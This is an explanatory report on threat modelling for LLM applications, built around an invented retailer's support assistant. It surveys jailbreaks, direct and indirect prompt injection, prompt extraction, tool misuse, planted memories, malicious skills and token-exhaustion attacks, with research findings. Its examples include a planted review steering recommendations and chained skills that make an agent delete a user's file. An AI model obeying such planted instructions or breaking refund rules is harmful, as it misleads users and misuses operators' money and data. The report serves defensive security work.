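# Threat modelling for LLM applications against non-specialist and automated attackers

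## What is a threat model for an LLM application?

A threat model is a structured description of what a system has to protect, who may attack it, by what routes, with what resources and to what effect. Engineers use it to decide, ideally before a product ships, which weaknesses to work on. An LLM application is a product that sends text to a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text, and uses the output. The application also includes the data and tools connected to the model. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and email summarisers are examples. Early threat models for these products mostly assumed that the attacker was a skilled person writing clever prompts. Attackers now include casual users, website owners with something to sell, scanning software, and AI models that attack other AI systems.

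### The parts of a threat model

Definitions of a threat model differ more in wording than in substance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes it in its *Threat Modeling Project* as a structured representation of everything that affects an application's security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners and researchers, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) say the aim is to produce an abstraction of the system, profiles of possible attackers with their goals and methods, and a catalogue of threats.

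To build a threat model, an engineer has to identify assets, entry points, trust boundaries, attackers and consequences. Assets are whatever an attacker could steal, spoil or use up. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six classes of assets for models sold as a cloud service: the model itself, the developer's prompts and application logic, user data, training data, the model's behaviour, and the computing time and quota that somebody pays for. Behaviour is an asset because a provider promises that its model will refuse certain requests, and some users try to make it comply with them.

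Entry points are where outside text or data enters the system. A trust boundary separates parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare application, divides the system into eight zones with different privilege levels, treats every data flow between zones as a possible attack path, and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That last assumption is standard, but it is much less reliable in LLM applications because trusted and untrusted text end up in the same prompt.

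### What goes into the prompt

The model is only one component of an LLM application. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions about its job and the rules that apply. The user adds a message. The developer's software may then fetch relevant documents (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation) and notes from earlier conversations, which serve as the application's memory. It may also offer the model tools, such as a database search or a payment function. An application that acts through tools over several steps is an agent, and the software that runs the tools and the control loop around the model is its harness.

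All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that involves typing database commands into a web form. Zhou and colleagues describe a privilege boundary inside the prompt, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's input below them and third-party content at the bottom. Nothing in current models enforces that boundary.

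Engineers therefore draw enforceable boundaries around the model. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a sketch by the security consultant GTKlondike from when OWASP was starting its list of LLM risks, has three. They separate the model from the outside world (users, web pages and emails), from functions that run on the company's servers, and from private data. The boundary with the outside world works in both directions, since someone who can steer the model's output can use it against other people. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) goes further and treats the model as an asset, a security control and a potential attacker at once. This means the model should not have access to anything that engineers would refuse to an attacker.

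### A retailer's support assistant

Take a retailer that runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant reads customers' messages, product reviews and order records, and it can issue refunds of up to $100 without asking an employee. (The retailer is invented, and so is the figure.)

A customer types a message into a retailer's chat window. The retailer's software puts the message after the system prompt, which sets out the returns policy. It then adds the customer's orders, recent reviews of the product and any notes from earlier chats, and sends the whole text to a model hosted by a cloud company. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to refund $40 on a particular order. If it requests a refund, the software passes the request to the refund service, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces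 a reply for the customer.

In the vocabulary of data flow diagrams, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues use for this step, the customer, the reviewers and the cloud company are external entities. The retailer's software and the refund service are processes, and the orders, reviews and notes sit in data stores. The trust boundaries fall here:

| Boundary | What crosses it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
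| Customer to assistant | Chat messages | A customer obtains a refund that the policy rules out |
| Reviews to assistant | Text from anyone with a shop account | A review steers the answers that other customers get |
| Order records to assistant | The retailer's own data, plus delivery notes that customers typed | Hostile text arrives inside a record that looks internal |
| Assistant to refund service | An order number and an amount | Money goes to the wrong person, or goes out many times |
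| Assistant to customer | Replies and links | One customer sees another's address, or clicks a harmful link |
| Retailer to model provider | The full prompt, and a bill for its length | Private data leaks, or costs run away |

Customers supply part of the content in the order records. This is easy to overlook because the records are stored in the retailer's own database, so a diagram drawn for ordinary software would place them inside the trust boundary.

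If the refund limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, the retailer is relying on the model to follow it. If the refund service checks the amount, ordinary code enforces the limit, whatever amount the model requests. That check still caps only individual refunds, not their total. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines a very similar setting. The attacker controls content but no code, and plants text in something like a support ticket or a product description to make the agent send a refund to an account the attacker chooses. The paper puts the tools and the surrounding software inside the trust boundary and the model outside it. It assumes that the planted text will sometimes work, and examines whether the framework then carries out the model's request.

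In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish between vulnerabilities, threats, attacks and risk. In the retailer's case, the vulnerability is that the assistant cannot distinguish a review from its developer's instructions. The threat is that the retailer loses money through unearned refunds. An attack is someone posting a review written to obtain such refunds. Risk combines how likely the loss is, how exposed the retailer is to it and how much harm it would do. The likelihood depends heavily on who is attempting the attack.

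### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output that its safety training or its operator's rules are meant to prevent. A customer who gets the support assistant to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken it.

In direct prompt injection, a user's own input makes an application act against its developer's instructions. For example, a customer might talk a shop's assistant into refunding an order long after the returns period has ended.

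In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the application reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, a rival seller could plant instructions in a product review that the assistant reads while talking to somebody else.

Writers don't always follow these definitions. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection or the goal of one, while NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as attacks by the application's main user. The labels matter less than the assumptions about who is malicious. Zhou and colleagues point out that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, whereas prompt injection research assumes a malicious third party and an innocent user. A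 retailer who planned only around the jailbreak literature would monitor the chat window but overlook attacks hidden in reviews.

### What an attack success rate counts

Papers on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the author counted. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as typically the share of attempts that succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that in jailbreaking studies it is instead the share of goals the attacker reached, where a goal is one forbidden request and may take many attempts.

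Suppose the retailer's testers pick 50 improper refunds, try to obtain each one ten times, and succeed in 50 of the 500 attempts. If they obtained each refund once, they could report the same results as a 10% success rate per attempt or a 100% success rate per goal. If they obtained only five of the refunds, but on every attempt, both rates would be 10%.

This mistake appears in published comparisons. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established rival on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 0.89 was based on the best of 392 responses per goal, while the 0.31 was based on a single response per goal. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a request that works one time in a hundred, 392 attempts give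 a 98% chance of at least one success. The difference in the number of attempts could therefore explain most of the gap between the two methods.

They also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat model. They sampled 50 responses to each request, on a setting that makes replies more random, and the automated judge scored at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. That figure overstates the risk, because many of the requests were hardly harmful. In the category on political activities, the team considered only one in ten a clear breach of OpenAI's policy. The judge also makes errors. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

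*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, states the general rule that a success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model. The success rate of an attacker who gets 392 attempts is a poor guide to that of an attacker whose account the retailer closes after the third.

### The attacker that researchers had in mind

LLM researchers took the practice of specifying attackers from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that make a classifier go wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual three parts of the specification, which are the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting malware classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the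 model and its parameters completely, to black-box access, where the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Capability covers what the attacker may change and by how much. For images, a common rule limited the change to any single pixel. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such limits nobody can test a claim that a defence works, because an unrestricted attacker could rewrite the model itself.

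NIST applies the scheme to generative AI. An attacker may want to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or get round restrictions on use. The capabilities NIST lists include sending queries, altering resources that the model will read, and modifying the model itself. The retailer's customer has the first capability and the reviewer has the second, and neither needs to know anything about the model's internals.

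Yet the early papers assumed an attacker who knew a great deal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and query the model. Carlini and colleagues told researchers to assume complete knowledge of the defence, and saw no justification for studying an attacker who was unaware of it. This was sensible because secrets leak, and a defence that survives a fully informed attacker will also survive an ignorant one, while the reverse does not hold. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the most common approach in robustness research because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

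Some attacks on language models take expertise and hardware to find but can then be used by copying and pasting. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, observed that earlier jailbreaks had "required significant human ingenuity". They instead automated the search for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model unlikely to refuse. The search needed the weights of open models, which are the numbers that training produces, and many runs of those models to test candidate strings. The strings also worked on commercial systems whose weights the team had never seen. On a set of harmful test requests, they succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time against Claude.

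The case for planning around the strongest attacker depends on having a defence that stops that attacker. NIST wrote in 2025 that current models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, and it advised developers to design systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. If the strongest attacker gets through anyway, a retailer can't use the worst case to estimate how much trouble to expect. That depends on how many people try, how often they can try, and whether they mind getting caught.

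Describing attackers by goal, knowledge and capability leaves little room for their skill, tools, aversion to being caught, or attempt budget, meaning the number of tries they can make before they run out of money or time or have their accounts banned. A fuller attacker profile would add these. Even the 2026 surveys sort attackers mainly by access. Zhou and colleagues sort them by the boundary they cross, and Natanzi and Tang by what they can reach and what they know. Anyone can open a chat with the retailer's assistant or post a review, but the older picture assumed that few people would know what to write. What changes when skill no longer limits who can attack?

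## How do the main attacks on LLM applications work?

Most attacks on LLM applications consist of putting text where a model will read it. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, describe the places where an attacker can do this. At each step, an agent's harness builds a prompt c from the history of the task, h, and from stored material, s, which comprises the agent's memory and its installed skills. (A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task.) The model M turns the prompt into an output y, and the harness turns the output into an action a. In simplified notation:

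c = φ(h, s),  y ~ M(c),  a = ψ(y, h, s)

Ruan and colleagues assume that the attacker can change neither the model nor the harness functions φ and ψ, but can write one of the inputs. A direct injection is part of the user's request, at the start of h. An indirect injection enters h later, in content that a tool fetched. Planted memories and malicious skills are in s before the task begins.

### One sequence of tokens

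Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022. The two attacks have a similar cause, but the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. SQL injection is possible when, for example, a web shop builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer typed as a surname. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command.

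*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't carry over to language models. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. The retailer's software can put a review in quotation marks and add a warning that it is only data, but these are just more tokens, so they may make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can always, in principle, trick into using its privileges for them.

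Developers use special markers to label which parts of a prompt came from the developer, the user or a tool. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank those sources in that order. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this ranking as a preference rather than a strict separation between the sources.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the markers have the intended effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained simple classifiers to recover the marker from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four open models, the style of the text outweighed the label, and the classifiers still gave a 76–88% probability that the messages were user text and never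 more than 20% that they came from a tool.

This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. The team hid the same command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent was summarising, and varied only the text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time where it registered most. The largest of the four models had about 120 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may differ. Still, the result helps explain why attackers can succeed by imitating the style of a more trusted source, without forging the markers themselves.

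### Jailbreaks and trained refusals

A jailbreak can succeed even when the model has correctly identified who is asking. Developers first train a model to continue text from a large, varied collection. They then train it to follow instructions and, using a much narrower set of examples, to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) identifies two ways these refusals fail.

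One type of attack exploits competing objectives. The attacker attaches the harmful request to a harmless-looking instruction that a refusal would violate, so the model has to go against either its safety training or its training to be helpful and continue text fluently. A second type exploits mismatched generalisation. The attacker puts the request in a form that the model learned to read from its broad training data but that rarely or never appeared in its safety training, so the model can interpret the request but doesn't refuse it.

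Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two principles and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken from the developers' red teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses), and on over 96% of all the requests tested. When the team reversed the instructions that created the conflict, the harmful answers disappeared, which supports the first explanation. Researchers still use this classification, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces one family of jailbreaks to a conflict between the model's tendency to continue text and its later training to refuse.

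Newer models provide weaker evidence for mismatched generalisation. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one known technique on its own got harmful output from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in one of seven categories (14.3%), while a combination of techniques worked in five (71.4%). They argue that safety training covered each technique but not the combination. But some of the techniques also give the model a seemingly legitimate reason to comply, so competing objectives could explain part of the rise.

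Old jailbreaks become less effective on newer models. Ye and colleagues cite success rates of 4% or less for standard jailbreaks against six OpenAI models released in 2025. But when they added text imitating the model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests, the GPT-5 models answered 17–52% of them and the other models answered more than 80%. The attack worked about as well when the reasoning was absurd, but rewriting the same argument in another style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. This attack combines a jailbreak with the role confusion behind prompt injection.

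Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon opens the retailer's chat window and pastes in a jailbreak prompt from a forum. The software adds the system prompt and sends everything to the model, which answers. The damage is the answer itself, a screenshot with the retailer's logo on it, and perhaps a complaint from the model provider. No money moves and no customer data leaks.

### Direct injection by a customer

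A customer who wants an improper refund controls only the chat messages. The model receives the returns policy followed by the customer's story, and its response depends on how much weight it gives each. Its training rewards helping the person it is talking to, and a plausible story makes the forbidden refund look like good service.

Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, tested a setting close to the retailer's. Their support agent had 33 tools and a written policy. The simulated customers could see neither, and had to get what they wanted by talking. One customer tried, for example, to have a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The team counted the share of conversations in which the agent failed:

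| How the simulated customer behaved | Failure rate across six models |
|---|---|
| Had a goal and some facts, but no prescribed tactics | 12–29% |
| Had a prepared story and changed tactics after each refusal | 28–48% |
| Did the same, after first completing an unrelated legitimate task | 42–66% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in every row. In a further test on two models, the team repeated the full policy just before the attack. The failure rate stayed at about 50%, so the models evidently broke the rule even when it was in their recent context.

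The table overstates the danger from ordinary customers in two ways. First, a conversation counted as a failure even when the agent refused the improper request, if it then didn't complete a legitimate alternative. Second, GPT-5.6 played every customer, including those who used no tactics, so even the weakest attacker in the test was probably more articulate and patient than most real customers.

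Attackers gain more from knowing a company's policy than from knowing jailbreaks. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that studied the company's policy and argued from it, which worked better than well-known jailbreak prompts or emotional pressure. Retailers publish their returns policies, so any customer can prepare in the same way. A single message can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested 100 scripted attempts to get improper concessions in ten service industries, scoring only the first reply to each. Airline support was the most vulnerable, and the most consistently effective technique was to split a request into innocent-looking parts.

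### Indirect injection through a review

David C illustrates indirect injection with a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening model to approve the CV. When the recruiter asks for an assessment, the software pastes the CV into the prompt, so the model receives the applicant's instruction alongside the recruiter's.

At the retailer, a rival seller posts a review of a kettle that includes a sentence telling shopping assistants to recommend a different one. Days later, a customer asks whether the first kettle is noisy. The retailer's software fetches recent reviews, including this one, and the model follows the planted sentence as if it were part of the customer's request. The customer gets a fluent, polite recommendation and has no reason to suspect it.

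Rijo describes StakeBench, a 2026 benchmark that ran 3,168 attacks of this general kind against two web agents. Indirect injections succeeded in 42–68% of trials and direct ones in more than 79%. Sometimes the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation while a competing seller lost out, so neither the shopper nor the seller would be likely to complain. The planted content can also be an image. In one test, altering only a product's picture raised the rate at which agents chose that product from 10% to 77%.

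Ye and colleagues got very different results when an ordinary injection told agents to upload a secrets file. All but one of the models followed the instruction at most 2% of the time, and the exception followed it 26% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and models. A likely reason is that uploading secrets resembles attacks that developers have trained models to recognise, whereas recommending a kettle is what a shopping assistant normally does. If so, commercial manipulation may be easier to carry out than theft.

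### Extracting hidden context

A customer can't see most of the prompt but can ask the model for it. Models are good at repeating and summarising text, and often the only protection for the hidden part is an instruction to keep it private. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions with one short request in plain English.

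The harm from extracting a prompt depends on what the prompt contains, as Natanzi and Tang point out. They advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover it. Suppose the retailer's system prompt says that the assistant may waive the returns deadline for customers who mention a bereavement. A customer who extracts that sentence knows to claim a bereavement, which makes a direct injection easier. The harm is greater if the software has fetched another customer's order by mistake, because the model can then reveal that customer's address. The model cannot reveal records that are neither in the prompt nor accessible through its tools.

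A third party needs a way to get the information out. One way is to plant an instruction for the model to include a picture in its reply and put private data in the picture's web address. The customer's browser then sends the data to the attacker when it loads the picture. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Such theft is possible when a system can read private data, takes in text that outsiders wrote, and can send data to them. Willison, cited by Rijo, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The retailer's assistant meets all three conditions because it can read order records, takes in reviews, and can include links in its replies.

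### Misuse of tools

Direct and indirect injections are more serious when the model can use tools. David C advises engineers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

Attackers can misuse even a tool that looks harmless, such as the one many customer-service chatbots use to email customers a transcript of the conversation. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti examined such chatbots over a few weekends, without automated scanners, and earned more than $50,000 in rewards for the flaws he found. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that the chatbot treated his request as coming from a real customer, then got it to write a phishing message and send it to someone else. The message was much more convincing than an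 ordinary scam because it came from the company's own address.

The refund tool is the obvious target at the retailer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a retail agent whose system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead and threatened to complain. Agents running on strong models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule. In the terms of Ruan and colleagues, the model produced a bad output y and ψ turned it into a payment without checking the destination. If the retailer's refund service accepts any account number the model supplies, a customer who persuades the model can choose where the money goes.

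### Planted memories

If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, an attacker can plant a false claim in one conversation and use it in a later one. For example, a customer mentions in March, falsely, that a manager has approved refunds on their account without the goods being returned, and the assistant saves this as a note. In May, the customer makes an ordinary refund request, and the software adds the note to the prompt, where it looks like something the retailer recorded. Anyone who inspects only the May conversation will find nothing suspicious in what the customer wrote.

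Even a true note can mislead an agent. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists ways customer-service agents draw bad lessons from accurate memories. For example, an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels may offer them to customers who signed for their deliveries, and one that remembers small refunds as a way to save money may treat them as a general rule. A customer could exploit this by collecting a few legitimate concessions first.

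### Malicious skills

Skills are an unusually good place to hide an attack because an agent is supposed to follow them. The attacker publishes a package that promises something useful, and somebody installs it. When a task matches the skill's description, the harness loads its instructions into the prompt and may run its code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that attackers can abuse even the description, since an overly broad one causes the skill to load for unrelated tasks. A virus scanner can recognise known malicious code but may miss a harmful instruction written in plain English.

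Jiang and colleagues recount the ClawHavoc campaign against ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. Within weeks of its launch, researchers found 1,184 malicious skills there from 12 publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The skills installed software that stole passwords, cryptocurrency keys and API keys for language models, and 91% also contained prompt injections that got the agent to help. Many were copies of popular skills under nearly identical names.

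An attacker can also spread a malicious instruction across several skills. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in which an earlier skill tells the agent to record its progress, along with a false statement that the user has approved some further step. A later skill then tells the agent to act on that record. In one example, the user asked for a summary of some files and wanted the originals kept. The agent wrote the summary, recorded that an original was "approved" for clean-up, and deleted it. Across six models, the chains achieved the attacker's aim in 512 of 690 attempts (74%). On GPT-5.4, they worked 84% of the time, compared with 17% with the steps merged into one skill and 3.5% for direct injection.

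The team also proved that an agent can't solve this by studying the record more carefully. Let FA be the probability that the agent acts when the user has forbidden the action, and FD the probability that it refuses when the user has allowed it. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of what the agent sees in the allowed and forbidden cases. Then

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the record looks the same in both cases, the two error rates add up to one, and an agent that never refuses a permitted action will always carry out a forbidden one. It has to go back to the user's original request to find out which case it is in.

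The experiment favours the attacker somewhat. Dong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the topic of the task and could rehearse, and they started measuring only after the agent had access to the skills. A retailer would first have to install the skills, perhaps as a free package for writing up returns. The first skill could then have the assistant record that a manager had approved a list of refunds, and the second could have it pay the refunds.

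### Running up the bill

Model providers charge by the token, so an attacker can do damage simply by making the assistant work. Natanzi and Tang list floods of prompts, very long inputs and expensive tool loops among the methods, and call the result "denial of wallet". The model complies because each request looks like work that somebody wants done. (A thief who steals the retailer's access key can run up a bill without touching the assistant at all, which is called LLMjacking.)

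Loops are costly because the harness sends the growing text back to the model at every step. If the first prompt has b tokens and each step adds d more, n calls use nb + dn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. For example, if the retailer's prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and each tool result adds 500, a question that takes one call uses 2,000 input tokens. A customer who gets the assistant to check one order after another for 20 calls uses 135,000, before any discount for repeated text.

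Dong and colleagues produced such loops with skills that told the agent to go back and begin another piece of work each time it finished one. Average token use rose to between 2.2 and 36 times the normal amount, depending on the model. Their mathematical model of token use shows why the increase can be so large. In its simplest form, a single stage uses k tokens and the agent returns to it with probability q, so the expected total is k/(1 − q). This is twice the original amount at q = 0.5 and 20 times at q = 0.95.

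### The least an attacker needs

None of these attacks requires access to the model's weights, and most need only what the retailer offers every customer. The requirements below are the minimum for an attack that sometimes works, and are much lower than those for an attack that works reliably.

| Attack | Least skill | Least access | Fewest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Copying a method that the model doesn't yet resist | Chat window | One |
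| Direct injection | Telling a plausible story | Chat window | One, though persistence helps |
| Indirect injection | Writing a sentence addressed to the assistant | Permission to post something it will read | One post, which can affect many customers |
| Extraction of hidden context | Asking in plain language | Chat window | One |
| Misuse of tools | Guessing what the assistant is able to do | Chat window or planted content | One successful tool call |
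| Planted memory | Making a believable false statement | An account whose chats the assistant remembers | Two conversations |
| Malicious skill | Writing misleading instructions (stealing passwords takes more) | A publisher account, and a victim who installs the skill | One package |
| Exhaustion of paid computing | None beyond sending long requests | Chat window | Many messages, or one that starts a loop |

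Some experimental evidence supports the low figure for indirect injection. Rijo cites a benchmark from Meta's FAIR group in which simple, human-written injections succeeded at least partly in up to 86% of realistic cases.

Access also determines how quickly an attacker can learn from failure. A customer in the chat window sees every refusal and can rephrase at once. Someone who plants text in a CV or an email may never find out what the model did with it. A rival seller on the retailer's site can post the review, then open a chat as a customer and ask about the kettle to see whether the attack worked.

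## Who are the non-specialist attackers?

A non-specialist attacker is a person with no training in security or in attacking models who relies on plain language, copied methods or ready-made tools. Some type into a chat window out of curiosity, or to get free use of a model or an answer it would normally refuse to give. Others never interact with the model directly, but put text in a CV, research paper or web page that somebody else's software then reads.

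### Curiosity and free computing

Someone can start misusing a company's chatbot simply out of curiosity about what else it can do. Gizmodo reports that in March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer coding questions and write Python programs. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat function communicated with its servers and built a way to use the bot as a free general-purpose model without an access key. The same month, a post on X advertised free use of Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's customer support. CX Foundation (2026), a site about customer service, wrote that Chipotle had since tightened its bot's limits but that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, still went beyond its intended purpose.

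Soltan clearly had technical skill, but people can use a tool like his without any. If a student asks the retailer's support assistant to correct some homework, the only harm is that the retailer pays for the tokens. That cost is negligible for one student, but a popular post could send thousands of students to the assistant.

### People seeking forbidden content

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) is the largest study of how ordinary people jailbreak models. It covers 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Two of the datasets came from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference, one came from a site that encouraged people to share their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations, and the other three recorded general use.

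The team identified jailbreaks by the toxicity of the messages rather than by looking for particular techniques. Classifiers scored toxicity from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. This produced 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, and the team treated everything else as ordinary conversation.

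They then took a sample of 103,981 conversations and compared the users' messages on twelve measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed. For each measure they calculated an effect size called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the value for a random message of one kind and Y the value for a random message of another. A result of 0 means neither kind tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means the two don't overlap. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary message about 60% of the time.

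Only one dataset covered a long enough period to show trends. Users' messages in it did not become more complex over time, but the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to a model update. They conclude that users are limited by a "bounded complexity ceiling", and that defenders can focus on attacks below it instead of preparing for endless escalation.

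### Does simple mean limited?

Simple messages don't show that the danger is limited. Creo and colleagues classified conversations by outcome because intent is hard to measure, which is reasonable, but the toxicity scores are only a rough guide to who was jailbreaking. A person who swears at a model that swears back can count as a successful jailbreaker, and a person who politely obtains instructions for making a poison may count as an ordinary user. Mixing rude conversations with real jailbreaks would tend to hide any difference in complexity between jailbreaks and ordinary chat.

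Even with perfect labels, the complexity of a message is a poor guide to the damage it can do. The simulated customers of Hashemi Rad and colleagues used a prepared story, some persistence and ordinary English to get improper concessions from a support agent. A limit on the complexity of attacks is reassuring only if models resist the attacks within it. If they don't, the limit means that almost anyone can write an attack that works.

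The measures also capture only the text of an attack, not the work behind it, which somebody else may have done. Few people seem to have pasted in strings like those of Zou and colleagues, since near-gibberish would probably have stood out on several of the measures. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then copy. For that reason, they call the present balance fragile and warn that publishing such attacks is risky.

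Finally, the study uses chat logs, in which the worst outcome is usually an offensive or dangerous answer. They don't cover someone who talks an agent into a refund or plants an instruction in a document. The study does support the narrower conclusion that people left to themselves don't write increasingly elaborate jailbreaks. The retailer should therefore expect attacks in plain language in its chat window, but it can't tell from this study how much they will cost.

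### Job applicants and academics

People with a stake in an automated decision have a reason to influence it. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could read but people couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page. They used simple visual rules to find suspicious passages, then had GPT-5 judge whether each was a deliberate attempt at manipulation.

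The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, and manual checks suggested that 86% of these detections were correct. The team also inspected 100 résumés that had passed both this detector and a second one, and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the résumés that passed could still contain hidden text, so it could be several times as common as the 1% flagged.

Very few applicants hid instructions for a model in their résumés. In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was professional content such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, or roughly one in 900 and one in 2,500 of all résumés. Zhang and colleagues also count hidden keywords as prompt injection, but keywords don't instruct the model to do anything, and applicants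 were hiding them before LLM screening existed. In the dataset with the longer history, 0.6–0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023 had hidden text. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

About 60% of the applicants who wrote instructions combined several known tricks, and 28% made a bare request, such as asking to be hired. None used the computer-optimised strings that appear in many research papers.

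Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got the jobs. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments that adding self-promoting text with no new qualifications reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did it. The advantage probably shrinks as more people learn to do this.

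Some academics have tried something similar on reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 papers, found on the public server arXiv in July 2025, with hidden text that told AI reviewers to be positive or to recommend acceptance. Seven of the 18 used identical wording, and Lin thinks their authors copied from one another. The true number is probably higher, because authors can include the text when they submit a paper for review and remove it before posting publicly.

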